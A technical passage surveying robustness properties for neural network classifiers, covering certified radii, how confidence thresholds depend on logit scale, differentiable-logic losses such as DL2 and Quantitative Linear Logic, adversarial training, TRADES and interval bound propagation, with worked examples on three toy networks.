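The steepest rates of the three networks hold for all inputs, not just those in the ball, so they also give certified radii. One can compare these radii with the true distance at which A no longer has the highest score.

| Network | Steepest rate | Certified radius, general test | Certified radius, logit difference | Distance at which A stops winning |
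|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 1.5 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| Early | 15 | 0.067 | 0.133 | never |
| Late | 6 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 1.083 |

The difference test is exact for Gradual, where the logit falls linearly with distance from the seed. For Early, it certifies a radius of 0.133, although the label is the same at every distance.

An exact test exists for every network with continuous outputs. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) proves that y is the unique label throughout a maximum-norm ball if and only if, for every other class i, the largest value of N(x)ᵢ − N(x)_y in the ball is negative. Continuity ensures that some input in the ball attains this largest value, so if the value is not negative, y is not the unique label at that input. The largest value is −0.5 for Gradual, Early and Late, so all three pass. The test requires finding the true maximum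 over the ball, or at least an upper bound below zero, whereas the margin certificate requires only L and the scores at the seed.

### The implications and their conditions

In the table, m is the number of classes, and the seed margin is the correct class's score minus the largest other score. A misclassified seed therefore never meets a margin condition. The output similarity and Lipschitz bounds use the maximum norm on the outputs.

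| If the network has | it also has | provided that | What fails otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz robustness, L | output similarity, δ = Lε | both use the same outputs and norm | the converse: Early, with δ = 1.5 and L = 1.5 |
| only ReLU and linear layers | Lipschitz robustness for some finite L | no further condition | √\|x\|, which no such network computes, has no finite L at 0 |
| minimum confidence, η | label constancy | softmax outputs and η > 1/2 | the converse: (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) with η = 0.52 |
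| label constancy | minimum confidence, η = 1/m | softmax outputs | any higher η |
| a minimum logit for the correct class | no guarantee of label constancy | – | (3, 5) with threshold 0.52 |
| label constancy | no guarantee of a minimum logit | – | (0.1, −1) with threshold 0.52 |
| output similarity, δ | label constancy | seed margin above 2δ | 51% falling to 49% |
| Lipschitz robustness, L | label constancy | seed margin above 2Lε | (1 − x, x) at 0 with ε = 1 |
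| minimum confidence, η | output similarity, δ = 1 − η | softmax outputs | smaller δ: 0.55 rising to 0.95 |
| output similarity, δ | minimum confidence, η | softmax outputs and seed confidence of at least η + δ | constant confidence of 0.2 |
| logit similarity, δ | probability similarity, (e^δ − 1)/(e^δ + 1) | no further condition | the converse: 10 added to every logit |
| an embedding with Lipschitz constant L | label constancy within r/L | the second stage keeps its label within r | an L that training encouraged but nobody proved |

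## Choosing a property and setting its thresholds

Specifying robustness requires choosing a property and a radius ε. Every property except label constancy also requires a second threshold (η, δ or L).

Casadio and colleagues rated the interpretability of label constancy as high, of minimum confidence and output similarity as medium, and of Lipschitz robustness as low. They consider ε fairly easy to interpret, because it is the size of a perturbation, and they think each further parameter makes a property harder to interpret. The Lipschitz constant L is the hardest to interpret because it is a ratio. To choose a value for it, a user needs a distance between inputs, a distance between outputs, and some idea of how the two should relate. For handwritten digits, it is hard to say what it would mean for two output distributions to be at most twice as far apart as the two images, even though each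 distance means something on its own and pixel differences are only a crude way to compare images. Casadio and colleagues still call Lipschitz robustness the most desirable of the four properties.

### Turning L into a distance

The margin certificate may make L easier to interpret, because it turns L and the seed's margin into a safe radius. The margin is in logits and L is in logits per unit of input distance, so the radius is a distance between inputs and can be interpreted as easily as ε.

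A Lipschitz bound should be considered together with the classifier's margins. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* states, "A Lipschitz bound alone is not a defense". Brau and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, which is trivial to certify because the distance to its decision boundary has a simple formula, but its certified radii are tiny if its margins are small.

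A large margin alone is no better. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have a very large margin, a very small loss and a very large local Lipschitz constant at the same point. In a variant of Early, for example, A's logit is 20 at the seed and falls to 19 over a distance of 0.001. The confidence in A at the seed is within about two billionths of 1, but the local Lipschitz constant is 1,000.

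Reading L as a safe radius turns Lipschitz robustness into label constancy on a ball of that radius. The rest of the property, that the scores hardly change very close to the seed, still has no everyday interpretation. The low rating therefore seems right for an L chosen in isolation, but too harsh for an L that comes with a margin. One can also choose L by deciding on ε, looking at the margins of typical seeds, and requiring L to be below margin/(2ε). With a margin of 2 and ε = 1, L has to be below 1.

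Brau and colleagues describe a type of network, the Signed Distance Classifier, in which L has a direct meaning. With two classes, its score, the difference between the logits, equals the input's distance from the decision boundary. L = 1 then means that moving an input by some distance changes the score by no more than that distance. Dividing Gradual's logits by 1.5 makes it such a classifier on the right half of the ball, where the score becomes 4/3 − x, the distance to the point where the label changes.

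### The scale of the scores

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number preserves the order of the classes, and therefore every label, but changes most of the quantities that the thresholds limit. The confidences and shifts in the table below are the same for Gradual, Early and Late. The values of L and the certified radius are for Gradual.

| Logits multiplied by | Lowest confidence in A | Largest logit shift | Largest confidence shift | L | Certified radius |
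|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.542 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 1.5 | 0.258 | 1.5 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.818 | 4.5 | 0.180 | 4.5 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 15 | 0.007 | 15 | 0.667 |

Tripling the networks' logits does not change any of their decisions, but it can change which properties they satisfy. If the requirement is a minimum confidence of 0.8, the original networks fail because their confidence drops to 0.622, while the same networks with tripled logits pass. If the requirement is output similarity on the logits with δ = 1.5, the original networks pass and the tripled ones fail. L also triples, from 1.5 to 4.5 for Gradual and from 15 to 45 for Early.

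Output similarity still depends on the scale of the logits when it is applied to softmax outputs. If the logits are multiplied by a small factor, they hardly change within the ball. If the factor is large, the confidence stays close to 1 throughout the ball, so the confidence shifts most at a factor somewhere in between. With δ = 0.2, the networks pass at a factor of 1/3, fail at 1 and pass again at 3.

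The right factor can be chosen by calibration, but not by accuracy, which depends only on labels. A network is calibrated if, among the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.8, about 80% belong to the predicted class. A common calibration method, temperature scaling, multiplies all logits by one factor chosen on held-out data, which is the operation in the table. In an uncalibrated network, confidence has no fixed relation to how often the network is right, so neither does a threshold of η = 0.8. If η is meant to have such a relation, the network should be calibrated before it is verified, because changing the factor later would invalidate the result. Even then, a proven minimum confidence of 0.8 does not mean that the network is right 80% of the time at the worst input in the ball, because calibration is an average over typical inputs.

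Comparisons between networks have the same weakness. A network may satisfy a given δ or L on the logits only because its logits are small. Casadio and colleagues' experiments used δ = 10 on scores between −100 and 100. A shift of 10 could be minor for one network and large for another, depending on how far apart their scores usually are. The certified radius allows a fairer comparison because scaling the logits multiplies the margin and L by the same factor. Dividing δ by the seed's margin also removes the effect of scale.

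Afzal, Akshay and Gupta (2025), in *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks*, found both extremes on public benchmark networks. The networks for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, had a confidence below 57% on every seed, so a property that applied only to seeds above that level held trivially. One correctly classified digit had a confidence of 23.18%. This may reflect the scale of the outputs more than real uncertainty, because scores of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the nine others give a softmax confidence of 23.2%.

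On German traffic signs, by contrast, the networks had 100% confidence on every seed. One of them labelled an 80 km/h sign as 120 km/h with 99.99% confidence after a change of at most 5/255 per pixel. Raising the confidence threshold to 98% did not help filter out such errors, and 42 of the 45 cases had a counterexample at every threshold tried.

### When the label should change

Label constancy assumes that every input in the ball belongs to the seed's class. That assumption fails for ambiguous images, such as Casadio and colleagues' digit with 51% confidence. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, add two cases. If a photo shows objects of two classes, the choice between the two labels may be arbitrary. Some mistakes, such as labelling a leopard as a jaguar, are understandable even if an attacker caused them.

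No network can satisfy label constancy at two seeds that have different labels and are at most 2ε apart, because their balls share an input that would need both labels. For example, if ε = 1 and seeds at 0 and 1.5 have labels A and B, the input 0.75 lies in both balls. Minimum confidence with η above one half has the same problem. Output similarity and Lipschitz robustness do not, because a network with constant outputs satisfies them at every seed.

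Wrong labels in the dataset cause a similar problem. If someone labelled a picture of a 7 as a 1, every network that recognises the 7 fails the true-label version of the property, and the verifier reports a correct classification as a counterexample.

Casadio and colleagues concede that the assumption is usually valid, since most datasets give each input a single label. They still recommend avoiding label constancy and minimum confidence where possible, because of these inconsistencies.

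Using the network's own label instead of the dataset's removes the contradiction between seeds, since a network that gives the same label everywhere has the property at every input. But a network that uses more than one label hardly ever does, as Wurm remarks. A strip in which the two scores are tied and both labels are acceptable would have to separate the regions of two classes, and ordinary training does not produce such strips. (Wurm gives the width as ε, but it has to be 2ε, because a ball centred in the middle of the strip extends ε to either side.) Label constancy is therefore unsuitable as a requirement for all inputs, though it can still be checked at selected seeds.

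One way around this is to use networks that keep regions with different labels at least ε apart and output "reject" in between, an approach Leino and Fredrikson build on. The other is to require a constant label only around inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) introduced an automated check of this second property over the whole input space, though only for networks with two to five outputs.

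*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) warns that such a guarantee can be empty if no input reaches the required confidence. On inputs from −2 to 2, Gradual's confidence never exceeds 0.881, so a requirement that applies only above 0.9 holds trivially. Tripling the logits leaves every label the same but raises the confidence at x = 0.8 to 0.917. The requirement then fails for ε = 1 because the label changes at x = 1.333.

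### Which counterexamples are real errors

How much ambiguous images matter in practice has to be measured. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues proposed that a domain expert judge the counterexamples that a verifier finds. The expert, whom they call an oracle, lists every label that would be reasonable for the altered image. If the network's label is on the list, the counterexample is a false positive. In one example, the network labels an altered 0 as a 6, and the altered image does look like a 6.

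Experts cannot inspect thousands of images, so the researchers used a group of classifiers instead, nine for the digits and thirteen for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photos of animals and vehicles. A label counted as reasonable if about 30% of the group chose it. For one digit network with ε = 0.03, by this rule, 48 of 695 counterexamples were false positives, or 6.9%. The researchers then checked the results by hand. Of the 48, 13 were real errors by the network, and 44 of the other 647 were false positives. The corrected total is 79 false positives, or 11.4%. (The paper gives 12.86%, which does not match its own counts.) For a CIFAR-10 network, the corrected total is 35 of 615, or 5.7%.

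By human judgement, roughly nine in ten of these counterexamples were real errors, so ambiguous images explain some of the failures but not most. The manual check covered only two small networks, each with ten classes, and the share of false positives could be higher where classes overlap more.

The same paper proposes a property that requires every input in the ball to get one of the labels that the group considers reasonable for the seed. On the digit network, this reduced the false positives to 22 of 682, or 3.2%. The number of verified seeds rose only slightly, from 294 to 307 out of 993.

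### The case for label constancy

Label constancy has no threshold besides ε. It depends only on which score is largest, so rescaling the logits cannot change the result. It also suits any system that acts on the label alone, such as a machine that sorts parcels into chutes by predicted label. A change in confidence matters there only if it sends a parcel down a different chute.

Users can easily find contradictory pairs of seeds before verification by computing the distances between seeds with different labels. Casadio and colleagues' advice to avoid label constancy therefore seems too broad. It suits datasets with many ambiguous inputs, but when the classes are well separated and only the label matters, label constancy most directly describes what the user wants.

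### Properties in between

Afzal, Akshay and Gupta define three intermediate properties that use confidence. In the formulas below, label(x) is the label the network assigns to x, and conf(x) is its confidence in that label.

**Relaxed robustness** ignores misclassifications with low confidence:

∀x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ label(x) = label(x̂) or conf(x) < τ

With τ = 0, relaxed robustness is label constancy, and raising τ weakens the property. In one example, a CIFAR-10 network labels an image as a horse with 85.64% confidence. Changing each pixel by at most 16/255 can turn the label into deer, but with only 24.13% confidence, and no misclassification in the ball reaches 80%. The image therefore fails label constancy but passes relaxed robustness with τ = 80%. That is reasonable if the system treats low-confidence outputs differently, for example by having a person check the image. If the system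 acts on the label regardless of confidence, relaxed robustness permits errors that matter.

**Strong robustness** applies only to seeds with a confidence of at least τ₁. For those seeds it requires

∀x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ label(x) = label(x̂) and conf(x) > τ₂

Strong robustness combines label constancy with minimum confidence, using the network's own label. Seeds with confidence below τ₁ pass automatically. In the paper's example, the confidence in the label "ship" falls from 96.17% to 22.21%. Ship remains the top class because the other nine classes share the remaining 78%. Label constancy and relaxed robustness hold for this image, but strong robustness with τ₂ = 30% does not.

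**Smoothness** limits how far the confidence in the seed's label t may move in either direction:

∀x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ |p_t(x) − p_t(x̂)| < τ

A classifier labels one image "truck" with 51.04% confidence. Within the ball, its confidence in "truck" rises to 96.57% for one altered version and falls to 3.7% for another. The fall violates label constancy because the label changes, but the rise does not. Smoothness, which Afzal, Akshay and Gupta present as a simplified form of Lipschitz robustness, is output similarity applied to a single softmax output, because its bound does not depend on the distance from the seed.

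All three properties depend on the scale of the logits. If the ball around Gradual's seed has radius 1.5, the label changes to B near the edge, but the confidence in B is at most 0.562, so relaxed robustness with τ = 0.6 holds. Tripling the logits raises that maximum to 0.679, and the property fails.

Leino and Fredrikson's alternatives use only the order of the scores, so scale does not affect them. **Top-k robustness** requires the set of the k highest-scoring classes to stay the same throughout the ball. A network can keep its label and still fail top-2 robustness, although the name suggests a weaker property than label constancy by analogy with top-k accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the top k. Suppose the logits are (5, 1, 0.9) and perturbations can shift each by up to 0.2. The first class stays in first place, but the second and third can swap,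 which changes the top pair.

Leino and Fredrikson define relaxed top-K robustness, which requires the set of top k labels to stay the same for at least one k up to K. With K = 1 this is label constancy, and a larger K makes it weaker. With K = 2, an image of two objects can pass if the same two labels stay on top, in either order. Their formula is slightly weaker than this description because it allows a different k for each input in the ball. If one perturbation swaps the first and second classes and another swaps the second and third, the formula holds for K = 2, although neither the top class nor the top pair is constant. A specification has to use the same k for every input to guarantee that one set of top labels stays constant over the whole ball.

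They also define affinity robustness, in which the user lists groups of classes that the network may confuse. The top-k set must stay unchanged and lie within one of these groups. For satellite images, a group could contain highways and pastures, which can appear in the same picture.

### Fixing ε or measuring it

Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, object to fixing ε in advance because the domain expert may not yet know what perturbation is acceptable. The percentage of seeds that pass also does not show how much change each input tolerates, and two networks with similar percentages can differ considerably in this tolerance. They instead run a verifier at a series of radii to look for each seed's critical ε, the largest radius at which the label provably stays correct. They then compare the distributions of these values across networks.

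Testing label constancy at a single ε can miss differences between classifiers. Gradual, Early and Late all pass at ε = 1, but at ε = 1.2 Late would fail and the other two would still pass.

Bosman and colleagues also found that images' critical ε values generally correlated strongly across digit networks, although less so on test data. Some of the fragility may therefore come from the images themselves. Images with a very small critical ε in several networks are good candidates for a manual label check.

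### Questions to settle, in order

1. Does the system act on the label or on a score? If it acts on the label, start with label constancy, or with affinity robustness if some confusions are harmless. If it acts on a score, use minimum confidence when only a drop matters and output similarity when a rise matters too. Lipschitz robustness is worth its extra parameter when smaller perturbations must also have smaller effects.
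2. Are the labels near class boundaries reliable? If not, remove or relabel the doubtful seeds, allow a set of labels for each of them, or switch to output similarity.
3. Are the scores calibrated? If not, calibrate them before setting any confidence threshold, or use a property that depends only on the order of the classes. For δ and L on logits, set the threshold relative to the seed margin.
4. Which ε has a justification outside the network? Sensor noise, image compression or an attacker's known limits can provide one. For label constancy, ε must also be less than half the distance between the closest seeds with different correct labels. If no single value is defensible, report the distribution of critical values instead.

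## Turning each property into a training loss

Each of the four properties is either true or false at a seed, but gradient descent needs a number it can reduce gradually. Training therefore replaces the property with a constraint loss that grows with the size of the violation. Minimizing this loss alone can produce a useless classifier, because a network with constant outputs satisfies output similarity perfectly. Training thus adds the constraint loss to the ordinary prediction loss, usually the cross-entropy −ln p_y(x), which is 0 when the confidence in the correct class is 1 and grows without limit as that confidence approaches 0.

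### The common scheme

For one seed, the total loss is

α · (prediction loss at x̂) + β · (largest constraint loss at any x in the ball)

The coefficients α and β set the balance between the two parts. Training repeats four steps:

1. Compute the prediction loss at each seed in a small batch of training data.
2. Search each seed's ball for an input with a high constraint loss.
3. Add the constraint loss at that input to the prediction loss.
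4. Change the network's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the total.

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes the slope of the constraint loss with respect to each input coordinate and moves every coordinate a small step in the direction that raises the loss, whereas ordinary gradient descent lowers it. If the result lies outside the ball, PGD moves it to the nearest point inside. It repeats this a set number of times, often from several random starting points.

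PGD can miss the worst point, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the largest loss in the ball. In the running example, Late's logits are constant from x = −1 to x = 0.75, so the slope is 0 and a search that starts there never moves. Only starting points in the last eighth of the ball lead to the worst point at x = 1. A single random start therefore misses it 87.5% of the time, and 30 random starts all miss it 1.8% of the time. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) used 30 starts per image for handwritten digits in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, where the ball has 784 dimensions instead of one.

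### Translating formulas with DL2

A differentiable logic supplies the constraint loss by translating a formula piece by piece. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, formalised several such logics in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They give these rules for DL2, the system that Casadio and colleagues used:

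- "a ≤ b" becomes max(a − b, 0).
- "P and Q" becomes the loss of P plus the loss of Q.
- "P or Q" becomes the loss of P times the loss of Q.

Losses are never negative, and a loss of 0 means the condition is true. A sum of losses is therefore 0 only if every condition is true, while a product is 0 if at least one is true. No rule translates "for every x in the ball" into a loss, so the PGD search replaces it.

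The table gives the losses at x = 1, which are the same for Gradual, Early and Late. The thresholds are stricter than in the earlier comparison, so that most of the losses are above 0.

| Property | Comparison at x = 1 | DL2 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Label constancy | 0 ≤ 0.5 (B's logit, A's logit) | 0 |
| Minimum confidence, η = 0.7 | 0.7 ≤ 0.622 | 0.078 |
| Output similarity on logits, δ = 1 | 1.5 ≤ 1 | 0.5 |
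| Lipschitz robustness on logits, L = 1 | 1.5 ≤ 1 · 1 | 0.5 |

The worst point depends on the property. Early's Lipschitz loss is 0.5 at x = 1 but 1.4 at x = 0.1, where the logit has already shifted by 1.5 but the allowance is only 0.1. A search for low confidence in A could stop at either point, since A's logit is 0.5 at both. The search must therefore maximise the constraint loss, as in Flinkow and colleagues' 2025 framework.

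Equivalent formulas can also have different losses. Dividing both sides of the Lipschitz inequality by the distance from the seed does not change the property, but it raises Early's loss at x = 0.1 from 1.4 to 14. The undivided version, which the 2025 framework uses, gives little weight to violations very close to the seed. For example, if the output changes at a rate of 100 over a distance of 0.001, the loss is below 0.1.

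The coefficients matter because a network can reduce a loss on the logits by shrinking them. Multiplying Gradual's logits by 2/3 reduces the shift to 1 and the similarity loss from 0.5 to 0, but raises the cross-entropy at the seed from 0.127 to 0.234. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the values in Casadio and colleagues' experiments, this raises the total loss slightly, from 0.227 to 0.234. With β = 1, it lowers the total from 0.627 to 0.234. The 2025 framework adjusts the balance between the losses automatically during training.

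Constraint training usually reduces accuracy. On digits with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, training for output similarity with DL2 reduced accuracy from 99.3% to 97.0% in the 2025 experiments. The share of test images on which PGD found no violation rose from 0.5% to 92.4%. With a loss based on fuzzy logic, which assigns truth values between 0 and 1, that share was 92.2%, but accuracy was only 86.3%.

### A loss for label constancy

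Casadio and colleagues state that label constancy cannot have a DL2 loss because argmax is not differentiable. Argmax returns the index of a class, and a small change to the weights usually leaves that index unchanged, so it provides no useful gradient for training. They therefore trained for minimum confidence instead and used extra training images to imitate the effect of label constancy.

But label constancy can be written without argmax, by requiring the correct class's logit to be at least as large as every other logit:

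N(x)_y ≥ N(x)ᵢ for every class i

Label constancy can be turned into a loss function, even in DL2, contrary to the claim that it has none. The property can be written as a formula requiring N(x)_y ≥ N(x)ᵢ for every class i, where y is the correct class. DL2 translates this conjunction of comparisons as the sum of max(N(x)ᵢ − N(x)_y, 0) over all classes. If the logits are (3, 5, 4) and the first class is correct, the loss is 2 + 1 = 3, and gradient descent lowers it by raising the first logit and lowering the other two. The formula differs from the argmax version only in counting a tie for first place as a success. Flinkow and colleagues used it in their 2026 experiments with Quantitative Linear Logic.

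The DL2 loss is exactly 0 as soon as the correct class's output equals the highest output among the other classes. It then provides no gradient to widen the margin, and a slightly different input may violate the property. One remedy is to require N(x)_y ≥ N(x)ᵢ + κ for some positive κ, which keeps the loss above 0 until the margin reaches κ.

The flat region also hinders the search for violations. Suppose Gradual's confidence must stay at or above 0.7. It does up to x = 0.769, but not beyond. The DL2 loss is 0 below that point, so PGD cannot move if it starts there. Without the cut-off at 0, the loss would be 0.7 − p_A(x), which increases from x = 0 onwards, and PGD would reach x = 1 from any positive starting point.

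Flinkow and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. Their lower bound on the correct class's logit is a single comparison, so how a logic translates "and" makes no difference. On digits, a verifier still proved the bound at 93% of the seeds on average for two logics without DL2's cut-off, against 24% for DL2.

### How "and" divides the gradient

With ten classes, label constancy consists of nine comparisons, one between class y and each other class. How the loss translates the "and" joining them determines how strongly training acts on each. DL2 sums their losses, which gives every violated comparison the same slope, whether the violation is 5 or 0.01. Taking the maximum instead would put the whole gradient on the largest violation.

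Three requirements for a translation of "and" conflict here:

- Idempotence: "P and P" has the same value as P, so writing a requirement twice changes nothing.
- Associativity: "(P and Q) and R" has the same value as "P and (Q and R)", so grouping does not matter.
- Shadow-lifting: an improvement in either part strictly improves the whole, so neither part loses its gradient.

Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no operation on two real numbers meets all three. If shadow-lifting means that the operation ∧ is strictly increasing in each argument, as Flinkow and colleagues define it, there is a short proof. Idempotence and associativity give

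a ∧ b = (a ∧ a) ∧ b = a ∧ (a ∧ b)

Because a ∧ x is strictly increasing in x, it can take the same value at x = b and x = a ∧ b only if a ∧ b = b. Similarly, a ∧ b = a ∧ (b ∧ b) = (a ∧ b) ∧ b, so a ∧ b = a. Any two numbers a and b would then be equal, which is impossible.

Every differentiable logic therefore lacks at least one desirable property. The maximum lacks shadow-lifting. DL2's sum is not idempotent, so a requirement written twice counts double. Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up associativity in the version of "and" they designed for Signal Temporal Logic, a language for describing how signals change over time.

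Quantitative Linear Logic gives up idempotence too, but only by a small constant. In this logic, lower values are truer and can be negative. The comparison a ≤ b becomes a − b, with no cut-off at 0, and "P and Q" with losses a and b becomes

(1/p) · ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

This is the log-sum-exp function, a smooth approximation of the maximum. The parameter p, called the hardness, controls how close the approximation is. Repeating a requirement adds (ln 2)/p to its loss, which is 0.14 for p = 5. The slope for the first part is e^(pa)/(e^(pa) + e^(pb)). Both parts always have positive slopes, and the part with the larger violation has the larger slope. The table shows the results for two comparisons violated by 2 and by 1.

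| Translation of "and" | Total loss | Slope for the violation of 2 | Slope for the violation of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (DL2) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Log-sum-exp, p = 1 | 2.313 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Log-sum-exp, p = 5 | 2.001 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

For label constancy with p = 1, this produces a familiar loss. If the conjunction includes every class, even the trivial comparison of y with itself, the result is

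ln Σᵢ e^(N(x)ᵢ − N(x)_y) = −ln p_y(x)

which is the cross-entropy. With another p, it is the cross-entropy after multiplying the logits by p, divided by p. Ordinary cross-entropy at a perturbed input is therefore already a smooth loss for label constancy. At x = 1 in the running example it is 0.474, where DL2 gives 0, so training continues to widen the margin.

The meaning of a given logical loss value is less clear. Fischer and colleagues proved that DL2's loss is 0 if and only if the formula holds. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, object that this is of little use because the loss is never exactly 0 in practice. It can be 0 for a single input, as the label-constancy loss at x = 1 shows, but their description is fair for an average over a whole dataset. They prove a stronger correspondence for their own logic, in which e^(−loss) equals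 the degree to which the formula holds. The theorem covers only formulas without "for every x", so the gap between sampled inputs and the whole ball remains. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proven bound linking the value of the loss to satisfaction of the original property. Their experiments also could not separate the benefit of allowing negative losses from that of approximating the maximum.

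### What adversarial training trains for

Adversarial training, the standard method for making networks robust, is older than these logics. It replaces the prediction loss at the seed with the largest cross-entropy in the ball, which it estimates with PGD. This fits minimum confidence exactly, because the logarithm is an increasing function:

−ln p_y(x) ≤ ln(1/η) throughout the ball ⇔ p_y(x) ≥ η throughout the ball

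For example, a worst-case cross-entropy of 0.654 corresponds to η = 0.52, and one of 0.105 to η = 0.9. Gradual, Early and Late each have a worst-case cross-entropy of 0.474, which corresponds to their lowest confidence of 0.622. Any worst-case cross-entropy below ln 2 (about 0.693) also guarantees label constancy, because the confidence is then above one half.

Casadio and colleagues instead match adversarial training with output similarity, but the adversarial loss compares the output with the correct label, not with the output at the seed. A network that gives the correct class a confidence of 0.2 everywhere satisfies output similarity with δ = 0, yet its adversarial loss is ln 5, about 1.61. Conversely, if a network's confidence in the correct class is 0.55 at the seed and rises to 0.95 elsewhere in the ball, the worst input for adversarial training is the seed, and the rise adds nothing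 to the loss. The 2025 framework paper mixes the two properties when it states that adversarial training looks for an input where output similarity fails and then trains the network to classify that input correctly.

Casadio and colleagues' classification is partly right, since a minimum confidence close to 1 also keeps the softmax outputs similar. But the minimum confidence limits their differences only loosely at the levels that networks usually reach on difficult images.

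Minimum confidence also has a direct DL2 loss, max(η − p_y(x), 0), but cross-entropy is easier to minimise because the DL2 loss has almost no gradient where the violation is worst. Suppose a perturbation lowers A's logit to −10 while B's is 0, so the confidence in A is about 0.00005. Raising A's logit by a small amount then reduces the DL2 loss by only about 0.00005 times that amount, whereas the cross-entropy falls by almost the full amount.

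A low average loss guarantees the property for only some of the seeds. If the true worst-case cross-entropy averages 0.1 over a dataset, at most about 14% of the seeds can have a worst-case confidence of one half or less, because each such seed has a loss of at least 0.693. This bound does not follow from PGD's estimate of the worst-case loss, which may be lower than the true value.

Data augmentation trains for the same property with a weaker search, adding randomly perturbed copies of the seeds to the training data with their original labels. In Casadio and colleagues' experiments, small networks trained with two extra images per seed were less robust than those trained normally. Augmentation made an 18-layer network more robust, but less so than the other methods did.

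Adversarial training reduced accuracy the most in the same experiments, from 88.2% to 85.1% on pictures of clothing and from 92.4% to 83.5% on traffic signs. Networks trained with a DL2 constraint lost at most 1.6 points, probably in part because they kept the ordinary prediction loss at the seed. On CIFAR-10, Brau and colleagues report a best result of 74% robust accuracy, from adversarial training with 300 million generated images. That figure measures resistance to known attacks and is not a proven rate.

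### Penalties that compare two outputs

Output similarity needs a loss that compares the output at a perturbed input with the output at the seed. The DL2 version is max(‖N(x) − N(x̂)‖ − δ, 0). TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), is an older method of this kind. It keeps the cross-entropy at the seed and adds a penalty for the difference between the softmax outputs at the seed and at the worst perturbed input. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

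Σᵢ p_i(x̂) · ln(p_i(x̂) / p_i(x))

The divergence is 0 only when the two outputs are identical. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of at most K means no class's confidence shifts by more than √(K/2). A divergence of at most 0.02 throughout the ball therefore guarantees output similarity with δ = 0.1. At x = 1 in the running example, the divergence is 0.168, so the shift can be at most 0.290. It is actually 0.258.

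The penalty does not use the correct label, so only the prediction loss corrects mistakes. Unlike the adversarial training loss, it also applies when confidence in the correct class rises. It has no tolerance δ, so it keeps reducing differences that a specification would allow.

### Certified training with interval bounds

All the losses so far use an attack, which may miss the worst input. Certified training replaces the attack with a calculation that covers the whole ball and may overestimate the worst case but never underestimates it. The simplest calculation, interval bound propagation, replaces each number inside the network with a lower and an upper limit. The lowest value of a weighted sum uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. The highest value uses the opposite limits. For ReLU, applying the function to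 both limits is enough.

For Gradual, x lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and the logit 2 − 1.5·ReLU(x) lies in [0.5, 2]. This is the exact range. The bounds for Late are exact as well. For Early, ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and ReLU(x − 0.1) in [0, 0.9], which gives

2 − 15·[0, 1] + 15·[0, 0.9] = [−13, 15.5]

The true range is again [0.5, 2]. The limit −13 comes from combining ReLU(x) = 1, which requires x = 1, with ReLU(x − 0.1) = 0, which requires x to be at most 0.1. No single input meets both conditions, but the calculation treats the two terms as independent.

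If the lower limits on the correct class's margins over its rivals are all positive, the label is constant throughout the ball. Computing cross-entropy from these limits gives a loss that gradient descent can reduce, because the limits consist only of sums, products and ReLUs. A value below ln 2 at a seed proves label constancy there, which an attack-based loss cannot do. The true worst-case loss is 0.474 for Gradual, Late and Early. The interval loss equals this value for Gradual and Late, but is 13 for Early.

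Early's loose bounds come from its weights, not from the function it computes. The formula 0.5 + ReLU(1.5 − 15·ReLU(x)) gives the same logit as Early at every x, but its interval bounds are [0.5, 2], the logit's exact range. Interval training therefore favours weights that make robustness easy to prove, as well as robust functions.

This preference can reduce accuracy a lot, so training has to introduce the interval loss gradually. In the original method (Gowal et al., 2019), ε grows from 0 to its final value while weight shifts from the ordinary loss to the interval loss. Newer methods combine the interval loss with an attack. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss. SABR computes interval bounds only for a smaller box around the point the attack found. For Early, a box from 0.8 to 1 gives A's logit a lower limit of −2.5 and a loss of 2.58, between the attack's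 0.474 and the full interval loss of 13. SABR's box leaves out most of the ball, so a low loss does not prove robustness, and a verifier has to check the finished network.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared four of these methods, each tuned with 300 trials per benchmark. They examined each method's whole range of trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy, the share of test images on which a verifier proves that the classifier gives the correct label throughout the ball. At small radii (2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small photos), SABR generally gave the best ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy. At the larger radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all four methods, including the original one from 2019, were competitive at some trade-offs. Kaulen and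 colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

Careful tuning also narrowed the gap between old and new methods at the small CIFAR-10 radius, where one older method gained almost 6% in ordinary accuracy over its best published result. However, as in most earlier work, the researchers chose the settings using the test set. When they repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a separate validation set, the results were worse in every case, so published figures overstate how well the methods generalise.

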